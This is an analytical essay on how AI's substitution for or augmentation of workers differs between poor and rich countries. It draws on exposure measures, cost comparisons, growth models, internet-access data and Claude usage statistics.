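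The same work can be harder to codify in a poor country than in a rich one. A bank with digital credit records can use software to assess a loan application, but a lender who relies on personal trust and a broker's word has no data to give the software. A job that sounds routine, such as loan clerk, may therefore require a lot of local knowledge.

This problem lowers the level of substitution in poor countries but may raise the substitution share, because the tasks that remain exposed are standardised ones that software can finish alone.

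A language model wrote these explanations, so they can suggest causes but can't confirm them. Even so, premise 3 is the best supported of the inferences from exposure data, because the ILO and IMF measures also place clerks among the workers AI is more likely to replace than assist.

### Premise 4: judgement, responsibility and AI agents

Professional and care work grows with income. Finance has one of the highest income elasticities, and health care employs a far larger share of workers in rich countries. It is less certain whether people will keep the core of that work, and the answer differs between care and office professions.

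Many of a nurse's tasks, such as dressing a wound, are not exposed because technology cannot do them, so they don't count towards the substitution share. A country could double its number of nurses without changing that share. Only care tasks that technology can partly take over, with the nurse still central, would lower it. Garg and colleagues give the example of clinical referrals, where software can screen the cases while a health worker remains responsible for the decision.

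For office professions, the premise relies on both judgement and responsibility. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by operating software themselves, have weakened the argument based on judgement. They can now research a legal question, build a financial model, or write and test a program under a person's direction. Some professional work that exposure studies treated as beyond AI's abilities a few years ago no longer is. Liu observes that earlier technologies mostly affected goods production and routine tasks, while generative AI affects high-skill services, which expand as countries grow richer.

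Responsibility is harder to automate because it depends on law and custom. In Garg and colleagues' example of engineering calculations, technology can do the computation and drafting, but a person must still approve the result. This requirement protects the role of engineer but not every engineer's job. If ten engineers spent 80 percent of their time on calculations and 20 percent on checking and signing, and software took over all the calculations, two engineers could check and sign the same amount of work. The firm would need the other eight only if it attracted more work or if checking the software's output took longer.

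Premise 4 is therefore more convincing for care than for finance, computing or law. This weakens the argument, because much care work is not exposed to AI and so adds little to either replacement or assistance, while the office professions make up much of the exposed work in rich countries.

### When the conclusion follows

Premise 5 combines two claims, that total exposure rises with income and that the substitution share falls. Total exposure does rise with income in the ILO, IMF and Atlas figures, and the growth of office work is an obvious reason. But substitution-leaning work also becomes more common as countries grow richer, so its share of exposed work falls only if exposed work as a whole grows faster.

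The main measures differ on whether exposed work grows faster than substitution-leaning work. It does in the Atlas and the IMF's figures, but it grows more slowly in figures based on the ILO's scores.

An invented example shows which premises matter most. Suppose that out of every 100 workers, a poor country has 2 exposed clerks, 10 exposed sellers and drivers, and 3 exposed professionals, while a rich country has 10 clerks, 10 sellers and drivers, and 25 professionals. In both countries, AI is more likely to replace workers than assist them in 80 percent of the clerks' exposed work. The table varies that percentage for the other two groups.

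| Substitution among sellers and drivers | Substitution among professionals | Substitution share, poor country | Substitution share, rich country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 30% | 39% |
| 40% | 30% | 43% | 43% |
| 70% | 30% | 63% | 50% |
| 70% | 60% | 69% | 67% |

The share is clearly higher in the poor country only in the third row, where technology replaces sellers and drivers but mostly assists professionals. In the last row, where AI agents have doubled substitution among professionals, the difference between the countries almost disappears. Clerks are central to the argument but have little effect on the result because the poor country has so few of them.

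With no exposure among sellers and drivers and 30 percent substitution among professionals, the shares would be 50 percent in the poor country and 44 percent in the rich one. The argument would then work roughly as its premises describe. But it would cover only five in every hundred workers in the poor country and leave out most of the people the ILO counts as exposed there.

### Manufacturers, service exporters and commodity exporters

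Middle-income countries have developed along several different paths, and these affect both how much of their work AI could change and how. If all countries followed a single path from farm to factory to office, income would be a good predictor of exposure to AI.

**Manufacturers.** Manufacturing has stayed above 22 percent of output in upper-middle-income countries since 2004, compared with about 15 percent in lower-middle-income ones, according to the World Bank. Factory work has little exposure to generative AI but much more to robots. *AI's Economic Impact* lists Viet Nam, along with much poorer Ethiopia, among the countries that specialise in the export jobs least exposed to AI, and predicts only small productivity gains and modest effects on employment there. But in Garg and colleagues' data, which include industrial machinery, plant operators become more exposed as countries grow richer.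 How large the risk of substitution looks for these countries therefore depends heavily on whether a study covers machines.

**Service exporters.** India developed an internationally competitive computing industry while most of its workers were still outside services. Services produce more than half of its output but employed only 29.7 percent of its workers in 2023–24, up from 26.9 percent in 2011–12, according to *Low Wage Trap Looms Over India's Services Sector*, The Wire's report on a study by NITI Aayog, a government think tank. Most service jobs are informal and badly paid. India therefore has a relatively small group of office workers whose jobs resemble those in rich countries, and a much larger group of vendors and other service workers. Its substitution share depends on how a measure weights the two groups, and its average income is a poor guide to either one.

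In commodity exporters such as Botswana, Zambia, Nigeria and Venezuela, industry's share of output is far larger than its share of jobs, because mines and oil wells need a lot of equipment and few people. Our World in Data uses these countries to show that output can be a misleading guide to employment. Export revenue can raise average income without moving many workers into offices, so a forecast based on income would probably overstate exposure to AI. If people spend the revenue on local services, as the theory of rising incomes predicts, many of the new jobs may be in shops, transport and government. Government offices would add clerks, whom every measure classes as more likely to be replaced than assisted by AI, while the evidence on shops and transport is mixed.

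These paths do not rule out a general tendency for the substitution share to fall as income rises, but they make that tendency a poor forecast for any particular middle-income country. Garg and colleagues likewise find that the mix of substitution and augmentation varies most among middle-income countries.

### If AI reaches manual work

Under the five premises, farming, construction and factory work are mostly unexposed to AI. That fits generative AI, but most workers in poor countries do manual jobs, so even limited progress in robotics could matter more than everything else in the argument.

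The World Bank's moderate scenario puts exposure in low- and middle-income countries at 25 percent of employment by 2035. *AI's Economic Impact* estimates that the figure would be just above 30 percent if these countries also moved towards the job mix of high-income countries at a pace that would close the gap in 40 years. In the advanced scenario, where AI reaches routine manual work, exposure exceeds 50 percent even with today's mix of jobs. Progress in physical AI could therefore add about five times as many percentage points over a decade as structural transformation.

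The scenarios rank occupations by their current exposure scores and lower the cutoff for counting an occupation as exposed. In the moderate scenario, the exposed share of occupations rises from about a quarter to about 42 percent. These occupations still hold only 25 percent of the jobs, because the largest occupations in poor countries, such as farming, have low exposure scores. In the advanced scenario, about 75 percent of occupations are exposed, but the remaining quarter could still hold close to half of all jobs.

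The order of the list therefore matters, but it reflects what generative AI can do, and robots might expose jobs in a different order. A cheap weeding or harvesting machine could expose farm labourers before many of the jobs ranked above them, and total exposure in low-income countries would then rise much faster than the scenario suggests. But machines that work in a large, orderly warehouse might be useless on a small hillside farm.

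None of these scenarios divides the newly exposed work into substitution and augmentation. The invented countries above show how much that division could matter. Suppose both start with a substitution share of 43 percent, as in the second row of the table. If 40 manual workers in the poor country become exposed, total exposure there rises from 15 to 55 workers. If 20 become exposed in the rich country, its total rises from 45 to 65.

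| Substitution among newly exposed manual work | Substitution share, poor country | Substitution share, rich country |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 36% |
| 70% | 63% | 52% |

Manual workers now make up almost three-quarters of the exposed group in the poor country, so the share there depends mainly on what happens to them. It is lower than in the rich country if an app diagnoses crop disease and the farmer decides what to do, and higher if machines do the harvesting. A higher share would match the conclusion of the five-premise argument, but it would come from fields and building sites instead of offices.

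## How wages, capital and scarce skills change the outcome

A farmer has no reason to buy a harvesting machine while labourers do the job for less. Structural transformation determines which jobs a country has, and employers then weigh the costs of changing those jobs. On costs alone, machines should replace more people in rich countries, where wages are high. Technology also needs equipment and skills that poor countries often lack, though it can sometimes do work there that no worker is available to do.

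### When a machine costs less than a worker

Suppose a worker earns w an hour and finishes A units of a task in that time, so each unit costs w/A. A machine costs R an hour to own and run, and finishes B units. A firm that wants to keep its costs down automates the task only if

R/B < w/A, or equivalently w > R × A/B.

The right-hand side of the second version is the break-even wage. Acemoglu and Restrepo's task framework is based on this comparison, which a firm makes separately for each task.

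*Workers, machines, and economic growth* (Zeira, 1998) uses the same logic to explain differences between countries. In his model, new techniques need less labour but more capital. If a technique saves l hours of work at wage w and needs k more units of capital at price r, it pays only when w × l > r × k. Highly productive countries pay high wages, so only they adopt the technique, and adopting it puts them further ahead.

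Cheap labour should therefore protect jobs in poor countries, and data on robots fit that prediction. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020) compares manufacturing wages and robots in 43 countries in 2010. A country with 1 percent higher wages typically has about 1.65 percent more robots per worker, so a country with twice the wages would have about three times as many. But the protection has limits. Middle-income countries' share of the world's industrial robots rose from about 5 percent in 2010 to almost 24 percent in 2016, largely because of China.

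### An invoice clerk in three countries

Most workers in miscellaneous clerical jobs in the United States earn between $2,084 and $4,114 a month in 2026, according to WageIndicator's *Clerical support workers not elsewhere classified*. Clerical workers in the Philippines earned an average of 739 pesos a day in January 2025, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *With P1,300 daily wage, managers remain highest-paid workers in the Philippines* (2025). The National Institute of Statistics of Rwanda's *Rwanda Labour Force Survey 2025* (2026) puts mean cash pay for all employees at 81,116 francs a month. Clerks there probably earn more, since allAfrica's *What's Shaping Rwanda's Labour Trends?* reports that service workers earn far more than farm workers.

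The example below uses the middle of the American range, 22 working days a month, and exchange rates of 58 Philippine pesos and 1,440 Rwandan francs to the dollar. The other figures are assumptions. A clerk handles 40 invoices a day. An AI service charges 2 cents per invoice, and a clerk then checks each one in a tenth of the time it used to take to process. Connecting the software to the firm's records costs $2,000 a year, and backup power adds $100 in the Philippines and $300 in Rwanda.

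| | United States | Philippines | Rwanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly pay | $3,100 | $280 | $56 |
| Clerk's cost per invoice | $3.52 | 32¢ | 6.4¢ |
| AI fee per invoice | 2¢ | 2¢ | 2¢ |
| Checking per invoice | 35¢ | 3.2¢ | 0.6¢ |
| Saving per invoice | $3.15 | 27¢ | 3.8¢ |
| Integration and backup power, per year | $2,000 | $2,100 | $2,300 |
| Invoices a year needed to break even | 640 | 7,900 | 61,000 |
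| The same volume in full-time clerks | 0.06 | 0.75 | 5.8 |

A firm with one clerk sends about 10,600 invoices a year, which is enough to make the software worthwhile in the United States and the Philippines but far too few in Rwanda. The AI fee for an invoice is lower than the cost of the clerk's work in all three countries. Even in Rwanda, the clerk's work costs three times as much, but the savings on 10,600 invoices don't cover the other costs of using AI.

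The size of the firm can matter more than the country. A Rwandan phone company with 20 clerks would save money by automating, while an American workshop that sends ten invoices a week would not. According to Rwanda LMIS, the government's labour market website, clerical workers make up only 0.96 percent of the country's workforce. Many of them presumably work for ministries, banks and other large organisations, so few may be protected by working for a firm too small to save money by automating.

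Errors also matter more where labour is cheap. If many orders are handwritten and the Rwandan clerk spends 60 percent of the old time checking, the firm needs 39 clerks to break even. AI costs more than it saves at any scale if checking takes more than 69 percent of the old time in Rwanda, or more than 99 percent in the United States.

The Rwandan result depends heavily on the clerk's pay. If clerks earn three times as much as the average employee, the break-even point falls from 5.8 clerks to 1.4. This possibility deserves attention because *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) shows that automation targets jobs that pay more than the workers could earn elsewhere. A clerk with a formal contract in Kigali may earn several times what she would make selling goods on the street. Her employer compares the cost of the software with her actual pay, so the low earnings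 of street vendors do not protect her job. They do increase the income she would lose if she were replaced and had to sell goods on the street.

### Why software weakens the protection

A firm that borrows $50,000 at 5 percent to buy a robot pays about $2,500 in interest in the first year. If the robot also loses a tenth of its price each year, its total first-year cost is about $7,500. A robot that did the work of two people earning the wages in the table would save about $74,000 a year in the United States, $6,700 in the Philippines and $1,400 in Rwanda, so only the American firm would buy it. Interest rates are often higher in poor countries, which would make the robot even less attractive there.

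An AI service doesn't need such a large investment. A firm can pay per invoice processed, and a price cut takes effect in Kigali on the same day as in Chicago. The same price is still harder to afford in a poor country, since 2 cents is 55 times as much relative to pay in Rwanda as in the United States. But once the fee is well below what the task costs in Rwanda, low wages alone no longer stop firms from using the software.

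In the example, cutting the fee to a fifth of a cent lowers Rwanda's break-even point only from 5.8 clerks to 3.9, because most of the remaining cost is for integration, which means making the software work in the firm's office. AI agents that can operate a firm's existing programs may reduce that cost too. If it fell to $200 a year, a Rwandan firm with a single clerk would save money by automating. The integration cost is therefore the main protection for the clerk's job, and it could fall faster than Rwandan wages rise.

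Such costs seem to matter in practice. The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the full edition of its World Development Report, finds that firms name lack of knowledge and high costs as their main reasons for not adopting AI.

### Low wages also discourage assistance

A tool that assists workers, like one that replaces them, has to save the employer more than it costs. If an AI assistant costs $20 a month and saves a clerk one hour a day, then at the wages in the table, the time saved is worth $387 a month in the United States, $35 in the Philippines and $7 in Rwanda. The Rwandan employer would not buy the assistant because it costs more than the clerk's time it saves is worth.

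At $20 a month, the tool pays for itself by saving less than 1 percent of an American clerk's time, but it must save 7 percent of a Filipino clerk's and 36 percent of a Rwandan clerk's. Where wages are low, only tools that save a lot of time are worth buying, and those are more likely to substitute for workers. Based on cost, poor countries should therefore have less substitution overall but possibly a higher substitution share. The Atlas shows this combination in low-income countries.

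This argument applies to tools that employers buy to save time. A tool may also improve the quality of the work or bring in new customers, and those gains need not be smaller where wages are low. A Rwandan exporter who wins a large foreign order with the help of a translation tool is paid the same for it as an exporter in a rich country would be. If most assistance in poor countries improves quality or brings in customers, the substitution share could be lower there than the argument suggests.

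### Technology designed for other workplaces

A machine's usefulness, as well as its cost relative to wages, can differ between countries. Inventors design machines for particular workplaces, and one that suits an American office may do little for a Rwandan one. Appropriate-technology theory starts from this idea. *Localized and Biased Technologies* (Acemoglu, 2014) traces the theory to a 1969 article by the economists Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz, who argued that technical progress improves the methods people already use, and perhaps some similar ones, but not every possible method. Better satellite guidance for tractors, for example, does not help a farmer who works with a hoe.

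In *Appropriate Technology and Growth*, Basu and Weil (1996) build this idea into a growth model. Firms learn by doing, so productivity improves at or near the amount of capital per worker that the economy currently uses. A poor country can use a rich country's improvements only after it has built up similar equipment. Technology therefore spreads slowly even if knowledge is free and adopting it costs nothing. In the long run, countries with identical policies still reach the same income.

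This model suggests that AI would at first cause little substitution or augmentation in poor countries, and more of both as their offices acquire computers and digital records. The model does not predict the balance between them. In the Atlas, capital per worker is the strongest predictor of how much exposed work leans toward augmentation across Garg and colleagues' 68 countries. But this is a correlation, and countries with more capital differ in many other ways.

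*Productivity Differences* (Acemoglu and Zilibotti, 2001) treats skill as the scarce input. In its model, rich countries do all the research and poor countries copy the results for free. Inventors earn nothing from poor countries because those countries don't enforce their patents, so they design for rich countries, where skilled workers are plentiful. Poor countries have equal access to the technology but too few people with the skills to use it well.

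Suppose skilled workers produce 60 percent of output in the North and 10 percent in the South. The table shows how much total output would rise if an invention made one group 20 percent more productive and nothing else changed.

| Who the invention helps | Gain in the North | Gain in the South |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled workers | 12% | 2% |
| Unskilled workers | 8% | 18% |

Northern inventors would choose the first invention, but the South would prefer the second. Acemoglu explains that the South would be richer relative to the North if inventors designed for the world's mix of skills instead of the North's.

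If AI tools mainly help trained professionals, this theory predicts less augmentation in poor countries. Their substitution share would then be higher, provided technology that replaces workers takes less skill to run than technology that assists them. That condition is plausible for payroll software, which needs little help once set up, but less so for an AI system whose mistakes only an accountant would notice.

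The prediction could also reverse, because generative AI may supply some of the skill that poor countries lack. According to Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, AI may widen the gaps between countries if it mainly helps skilled workers and capable firms, but could narrow them if it makes new methods easier to learn and use in weaker economies. They estimate that a country in the lowest productivity group takes about 65 years to leave it if its human capital is below a certain threshold, and about 25 years if it is above. These estimates describe past patterns, which could change if AI reduces the need for schooling, but they suggest that access to the software alone is unlikely to be enough.

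### How robots abroad can affect workers at home

Alonso and colleagues model two regions that differ only in their overall productivity. Their "robots" include AI and any other capital that can closely substitute for labour. Investors can put their money in either region, so robots cost the same in both, and firms choose the cheapest mix of robots and people. This gives

(Z_A / L_A) / (Z_D / L_D) = (w_A / w_D)^σ,

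where Z is the number of robots, L is labour, w is the wage, and A and D stand for the advanced and the developing region. σ is the elasticity of substitution between robots and labour. If wages are ten times as high in the advanced region, it uses ten times as many robots per worker when σ is 1, a hundred times as many when σ is 2, and a thousand times as many when σ is 3.

The researchers model better technology by making robots twice as productive in both regions. At the start, output per person is 15 times as high in the advanced region as in the other, and robots account for 4 percent of the advanced region's income. When σ is 1, both regions grow by the same percentage. When σ is higher, the advanced region gains more because robots already do more of its work. Wages eventually rise in both regions, but labour's share of output falls further in the advanced one.

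The developing region can lose out in two other ways. One is through investment. When σ is 3, savings leave the developing region to pay for robots in the advanced one. The developing region's output falls for a time, and its wages fall further than the advanced region's before recovering. Closing the border to capital would prevent most of these declines, but the region would lose nearly all its long-run gains in consumption because its savers could no longer earn income from robots abroad.

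The other is through trade, which the researchers add in a version of the model with two goods and two skill levels. Robots replace unskilled workers more easily than skilled ones, so goods that need a lot of unskilled labour become cheaper. A country that exports those goods earns less for them and can end up permanently poorer.

Most of the substitution in this model happens in rich countries, as the cost condition predicts. But a garment worker in a poor country can lose income because of robots abroad if investors move their money elsewhere or the price of shirts falls. Exposure measures don't capture this effect because they cover only what technology could do in her own workplace.

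The model provides little evidence about the substitution share, because it assumes from the start that robots compete with labour. Only the version with two skill levels allows robots to complement some workers. The results also depend on σ, for which there are only rough estimates, between 1.5 and 3.

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, also find a widening gap, using a different model that combines each country's exposure to AI, its readiness for AI, and its access to data and technology. AI could boost growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries, and better preparation in poorer countries would probably not close the gap completely.

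### Informality

Informal workers, such as street vendors and unregistered tailors, make up much of the workforce in poor countries. In the Atlas, countries with more informality have less work exposed to AI, but substitution makes up a larger share of that exposed work. When Garg and colleagues compare 92 countries and hold income constant, however, countries with more informality have a lower substitution share.

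An invented example shows how both can be true.

| Country | Income | Informal workers | Substitution share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | 90% | 44% |
| B | Low | 80% | 46% |
| C | Higher | 40% | 35% |
| D | Higher | 30% | 37% |

Of the four countries, the two with the most informality have the highest substitution shares, but within each pair, the more informal country has the lower share. The first pattern exists because poor countries tend to have both more informality and more substitution-heavy exposure, so it does not show that informality itself leads to substitution.

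Garg and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the second pattern. One is that a firm that registers its workers has to pay taxes and social contributions. If these raise the cost of labour by more than the workers' productivity grows, the firm has a stronger reason to replace them. In the cost condition, a 20 percent contribution raises w by 20 percent and leaves the cost of the machine unchanged. Garg and colleagues cite research from Brazil in which stricter enforcement against informal hiring raised labour costs, especially for less productive formal firms. This supports the first step of the explanation but does not show that those firms then automated.

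The other explanation is that formal firms keep better records, borrow more easily and organise work more systematically, which makes automation feasible. This would explain why exposure rises with formality. It is less clear why AI would tend to replace workers rather than assist them in the additional exposed work, and Garg and colleagues suggest that this may depend on how managers use the technology.

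Neither explanation has been tested directly with data on firms, and the reversal may not be robust. The adjustment assumes a straight-line relationship with the logarithm of income, so a curved one could distort the result. The Atlas's American task list also fits informal work poorly, so in countries with many informal workers, its labels may describe formal offices better than they describe those workers.

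The distinction between substitution and augmentation also works differently for many informal workers, because they have no employer who could dismiss them. If a phone app takes over a market trader's bookkeeping, it replaces her labour in that task, but she can use the time to sell more or go home earlier. The greater risk to her income is probably competition, for example from a supermarket chain that uses AI to lower its prices.

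### A clinic with no radiologist

Software that looks for signs of disease in chest X-rays might replace some of the radiologists' hours in a well-staffed city hospital. In a district hospital with one radiologist and a long queue of images, it might assist her by picking out the most worrying ones. A rural clinic might have an X-ray machine but no radiologist, so images go unread or wait weeks for a specialist in the capital. With the software, a nurse there can get results at once and act on them.

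Reading X-rays with software at the clinic is better counted as new work that the technology makes possible than as replacement or augmentation. The software does the core of the radiologist's task, but it saves no labour there because nobody was doing the task. The nurse can treat more patients correctly, which resembles augmentation, although reading X-rays was never part of her job. The software could still replace people later if the health ministry decided to train fewer radiologists.

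Existing measures overlook a clinic that has no radiologist and uses software to read X-rays. A measure that weights occupations by employment gives radiologists no weight in a country that has none, so the software does not raise the country's measured exposure to AI. The Atlas could count reading X-rays as exposed, but it would not show that the clinic had no radiologist to replace.

The cost condition also changes if no radiologist will work in the village for a wage the clinic can afford. The clinic then has to compare the cost of the software with the value of a diagnosis, or with the price of sending the patient to the capital, instead of with a wage. The software can therefore be worthwhile even in a country where almost all other labour is cheap.

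The World Bank argues from such cases that AI could be most valuable where specialists are hardest to find. AI can now do non-routine mental work and help people make decisions, and the skills for this work are relatively scarce in developing countries. The shortage of radiologists, for example, is worst in low- and lower-middle-income countries. Generative AI may also lower an occupation's entry requirements by taking on some of its more expert tasks, so that people with less training could do the job. This is the opposite of the mismatch in Acemoglu and Zilibotti's model, where new technology is of little use without skilled workers.

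The World Bank qualifies this argument in several ways. AI learns from data mostly drawn from a few economies and languages, so it may be poorly suited to others. Adapting an existing system costs far less than building one, but the skills, infrastructure and other inputs it needs take a long time to develop. Even with these in place, people may not use the system. In public services, the main barriers in poorer countries are a lack of skills, poor connectivity and weak support for local languages.

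Checking AI's work is especially hard when no expert is available. The American clerk can correct the software's invoices because she knows how to prepare one, but the nurse may be unable to tell that the software has misread an X-ray. The places with the most to gain from AI may therefore also be the least able to catch its mistakes. A specialist could review a sample of the images remotely, which would require far fewer radiologists than reading all of them.

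There is still little evidence on how AI in health care affects patients. According to the World Bank, only 0.2 percent of articles on the subject measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Few AI health tools have had good enough evaluations to justify large-scale use.

The software also creates work for other people. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 10 have tuberculosis, and the software detects 90 percent of the cases but wrongly flags 10 percent of the healthy people. It flags 9 people with the disease and 99 without it, so 108 people need a laboratory test and only one in 12 of them is ill. If the clinic has the staff and supplies for those tests, the software helps it find nine patients it might have missed. Otherwise, the nine are hard to tell apart from the other 99, and some may never get treatment.

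## Internet access and how AI is actually used

A chatbot can help a shop assistant only if she has internet access. Gmyrek and colleagues argue that poor countries could therefore see the losses from AI before the benefits, even though most of their exposed jobs lean towards augmentation in the ILO's index. Clerks and other workers whom AI could replace mostly have internet access, so displacement could come quickly. Many of the sellers and drivers whom AI could assist are offline, so they would have to wait for any productivity gains.

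The argument started with a 2024 study of Latin America and the Caribbean by some of the same researchers. According to Gmyrek and colleagues, the 2024 study found that workers in nearly half of the jobs AI could augment lacked basic digital technology at work. The researchers called the pattern "small buffer, big bottlenecks" because poor access did little to protect workers from automation but kept many others from benefiting. The newer study looks for the same pattern in about 50 countries with 43 percent of the world's employment.

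### Matching exposed jobs to internet connections

Gmyrek and colleagues combine each worker's exposure category with whether that person has internet access. Surveys in 32 of the countries include data on access. In Latin America and West Africa, the data are about the household's connection. For the mostly rich countries in PIAAC, the researchers use a question about computers, phones and tablets outside work. They chose that question because it put internet access in Chile at 97.2 percent, almost the same as the 97.4 percent in Chile's household survey.

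For the other 18 countries, they predict access with a statistical model. It uses the worker's age, sex, education, occupation and sector, along with national figures such as electricity access and mobile subscriptions. If E is 1 for a worker in an exposed job and 0 for anyone else, and p is the worker's predicted probability of having internet access, then

exposed and connected = E × p, and exposed but unconnected = E × (1 − p).

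A shop assistant with a 30 percent chance of having internet access counts as 0.3 of a connected worker and 0.7 of an unconnected one. In countries with survey data, this probability, p, is either 1 or 0.

| Workers | Share with internet access |
|---|---|
| Shop assistants, Poland | Nearly all |
| Shop assistants, Guinea-Bissau | 4.3% |
| Car, taxi and van drivers, Guinea-Bissau | 7.8% |
| All workers in exposed jobs, Mali | 10% |
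| Graduates in jobs open to automation, low-income countries | 72% |

In Mali, 12 percent of jobs are exposed to AI, but only 1.2 percent of all workers have both an exposed job and an internet connection. In Switzerland and Singapore, about a third of workers have exposed jobs, and all of those workers are online.

Across the whole sample, 441.8 million workers have jobs that lean towards augmentation, and 66.9 million of them (15 percent) have no internet access. This share is much lower than in Mali because richer and larger countries dominate the total. The true number without access is probably higher, since the sample covers only about a third of employment in low-income countries and leaves out China for lack of data.

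Some of these figures are less certain than they look. Those for India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, where a large share of the sample's workers live, rely on predicted internet access. The model that predicts access classifies 83 percent of people correctly where the researchers can check it, but in rich countries, guessing that everyone is online would be right almost every time. The surveys for Mali and Guinea-Bissau date from 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many people there may have gone online since.

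The gap between 72 percent and 4.3 percent also overstates how much access depends on the type of job. The higher figure covers only graduates, who are more likely to be online whatever their job, while most shop assistants in Guinea-Bissau presumably have much less schooling. A fairer test would compare graduates in both kinds of job. Gmyrek and colleagues find that most of the automatable jobs in low-income countries are digital, but part of the gap in access probably reflects education and income.

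### Does a home connection put a clerk at risk?

A clerk's internet access at home has little to do with whether her employer can replace her with software. The employer's systems and costs matter more. A bank in Bamako could install software that processes loan forms and cut its clerical staff even if none of the clerks had internet at home. If an office kept its records on paper, a clerk with a smartphone could keep her job there for years. The Rwandan firms needed about six clerks before invoice software paid for itself.

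Home internet access is a better guide to augmentation, especially for people who work for themselves. A market trader uses her own phone for work, so if she has no connection, she can't use a chatbot to write to suppliers. For employees, home access is a weaker guide, because an employer can supply a tablet or ban phones at work.

The Latin American study used access at work, which is more relevant to both halves of the argument. Its results suggest that internet access can be much more common at home than at work. In Chile almost everyone is online outside work, yet across the region nearly half of the jobs that AI could augment lacked basic digital tools. If the same is true elsewhere, the 66.9 million figure understates the bottleneck. Home access would also overstate how ready the clerks' workplaces are for automation, so displacement could be slower than the argument implies.

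Gmyrek and colleagues also treat internet access as a risk for one group and an opportunity for the other. But a clerk who is online can use AI to work faster, learn bookkeeping or look for another job. Whether she gains or loses depends on how her employer responds and how much more work there is to do.

Displacement can also raise productivity. If a bank processes the same number of loans with fewer clerks, its output per worker rises at once. The bank's owners and perhaps its customers benefit, but the clerks do not. The argument that disruption comes before any productivity gain is therefore more precise as a claim about who benefits first.

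Fewer than 3 percent of workers in low-income countries have jobs in the ILO's automation group, so few jobs are at immediate risk. These are often among the better jobs, so losing them could matter more than the percentage suggests, but AI would neither replace nor assist most workers in these countries soon. There is fairly strong evidence that many people in the poorest countries can't yet use AI, but much weaker evidence that AI will replace workers there before it assists them, because the study has no data on what employers have installed.

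### Phones, voice calls and offline tools

Some AI tools work by voice call or text message, so people can use them on a basic phone without internet access. This matters in developing countries, where the World Bank reports that many more adults own a mobile phone than own a smartphone. Ask Viamo Anything, for example, answers spoken questions over an ordinary call, so its users don't need to be able to read either.

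Other tools run on the phone itself. Nuru, an app that diagnoses crop disease from a photo of a leaf, works offline and has been more accurate than agricultural advisers. Such tools are becoming easier to build because smaller models can now do what only larger ones could before. In 2022, the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters, the internal values that store what a model has learned. By 2024, the smallest had 3.8 billion and could run on a laptop or a good phone.

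These tools could narrow the gap, but many serve people who aren't covered by the argument about sellers and drivers. Nuru helps farmers, whose jobs are rated as barely exposed in the ILO's index. Rori, a mathematics tutor that works by text message, helps pupils. In a randomised trial in Ghana, two half-hour sessions a week with Rori for eight months produced nearly a year's worth of extra learning, for about $5 per student.

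The closest example for small traders is an AI assistant in Kenya that advised business owners over WhatsApp on stock, customers and marketing. Although all these owners had internet access, only those whose businesses were already doing well benefited, because they were better at choosing and applying the advice.

Small models are less capable than large ones, especially at complex or open-ended tasks, and even the largest models perform far worse in African languages than in English or French. Companies may not build tools for people who can't pay much. Offline tools can also help employers replace workers. A firm with an unreliable connection could use a small model on an office laptop to read invoices, which would remove one obstacle to replacing its clerks.

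### Who uses AI

In April 2025, ChatGPT use among internet users was 36 times as high in high-income countries as in low-income countries, according to the World Development Report. Exposure is three times as high in the richer group, so even if use rose in proportion to exposure, a twelvefold gap would remain. Language, price and skills probably account for some of it, and some people may use other chatbots.

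Surveys of firms show a much smaller gap. In 2026, the World Bank asked firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Thailand and the United States about AI. On average, about a fifth of small firms in the six developing countries used AI chatbots in their operations, compared with a quarter in the United States. The gap is wider for more complex uses of AI.

The two results are compatible because they describe different people. None of the six developing countries is in the low-income group, and the survey covers only formal firms with at least five employees, while more than half of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries work for themselves. A firm may also count as a user when only one manager has tried a chatbot. About 30 percent of workers in the surveyed developing-country firms use a computer every day, which means many of the others may have no direct contact with AI.

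The firm survey also suggests that a firm's own characteristics matter more than whether its workers are online at home. Firms with better management, a record of innovation, better access to markets and higher productivity are much more likely to adopt AI. The World Bank attributes about two-thirds of the expected gap in productivity gains between advanced and developing economies to wider adoption in the advanced ones.

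Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its model Claude, compares more countries but covers only one company's product. Its usage index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age people, so a score of 1 means average use per person. In August 2025, Anthropic put Singapore at 4.57, the United States at 3.62, Indonesia at 0.36, India at 0.27 and Nigeria at 0.20. Countries with 1 percent higher income per person typically have about 0.7 percent more use per person, so a country with ten times the income of another typically has about five times the use per person.

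Poorer countries do not appear to be catching up in AI use. Anthropic (2026) found that the 20 countries with the most use per person accounted for 48 percent of population-adjusted use by February 2026, up from 45 percent. Within the United States, use became more even over the same period. The international figures might differ for a cheaper or more widely available product.

### Delegating to Claude or working with it

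Anthropic also records how people use Claude. It counts a conversation as "automation" if the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth, such as translating a document, or mainly sends corrections until the task is done. It counts a conversation as "augmentation" if the user learns something, develops the work with Claude over several rounds or asks for comments on a draft. In November 2025, 45 percent of conversations on the Claude.ai website and apps were automation and 52 percent were augmentation (Anthropic, 2026).

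People in countries with less Claude use per person, which are mostly poorer, delegate more to Claude and leave more decisions to it. This could be because they ask for tasks that are easier to hand over, so the September 2025 report adjusts for each country's mix of tasks.

Anthropic calculates the automation share expected from each country's mix of detailed O*NET tasks. Suppose 60 percent of a country's conversations are about programming and 40 percent are about writing. If users worldwide delegate 50 percent of programming tasks and 30 percent of writing tasks, the country's expected automation share is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30 = 42 percent. An actual share of 50 percent would be eight points higher than expected. Anthropic then checks whether countries with higher use per person than expected from their task mix also have lower automation shares than expected.

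When a country's usage index is one point higher, its automation share is about 3.1 percentage points lower. The difference between the indexes of India and the United States would correspond to a difference of about 10 percentage points in automation share. The adjusted comparison uses Claude use per person rather than income, although the two are closely related.

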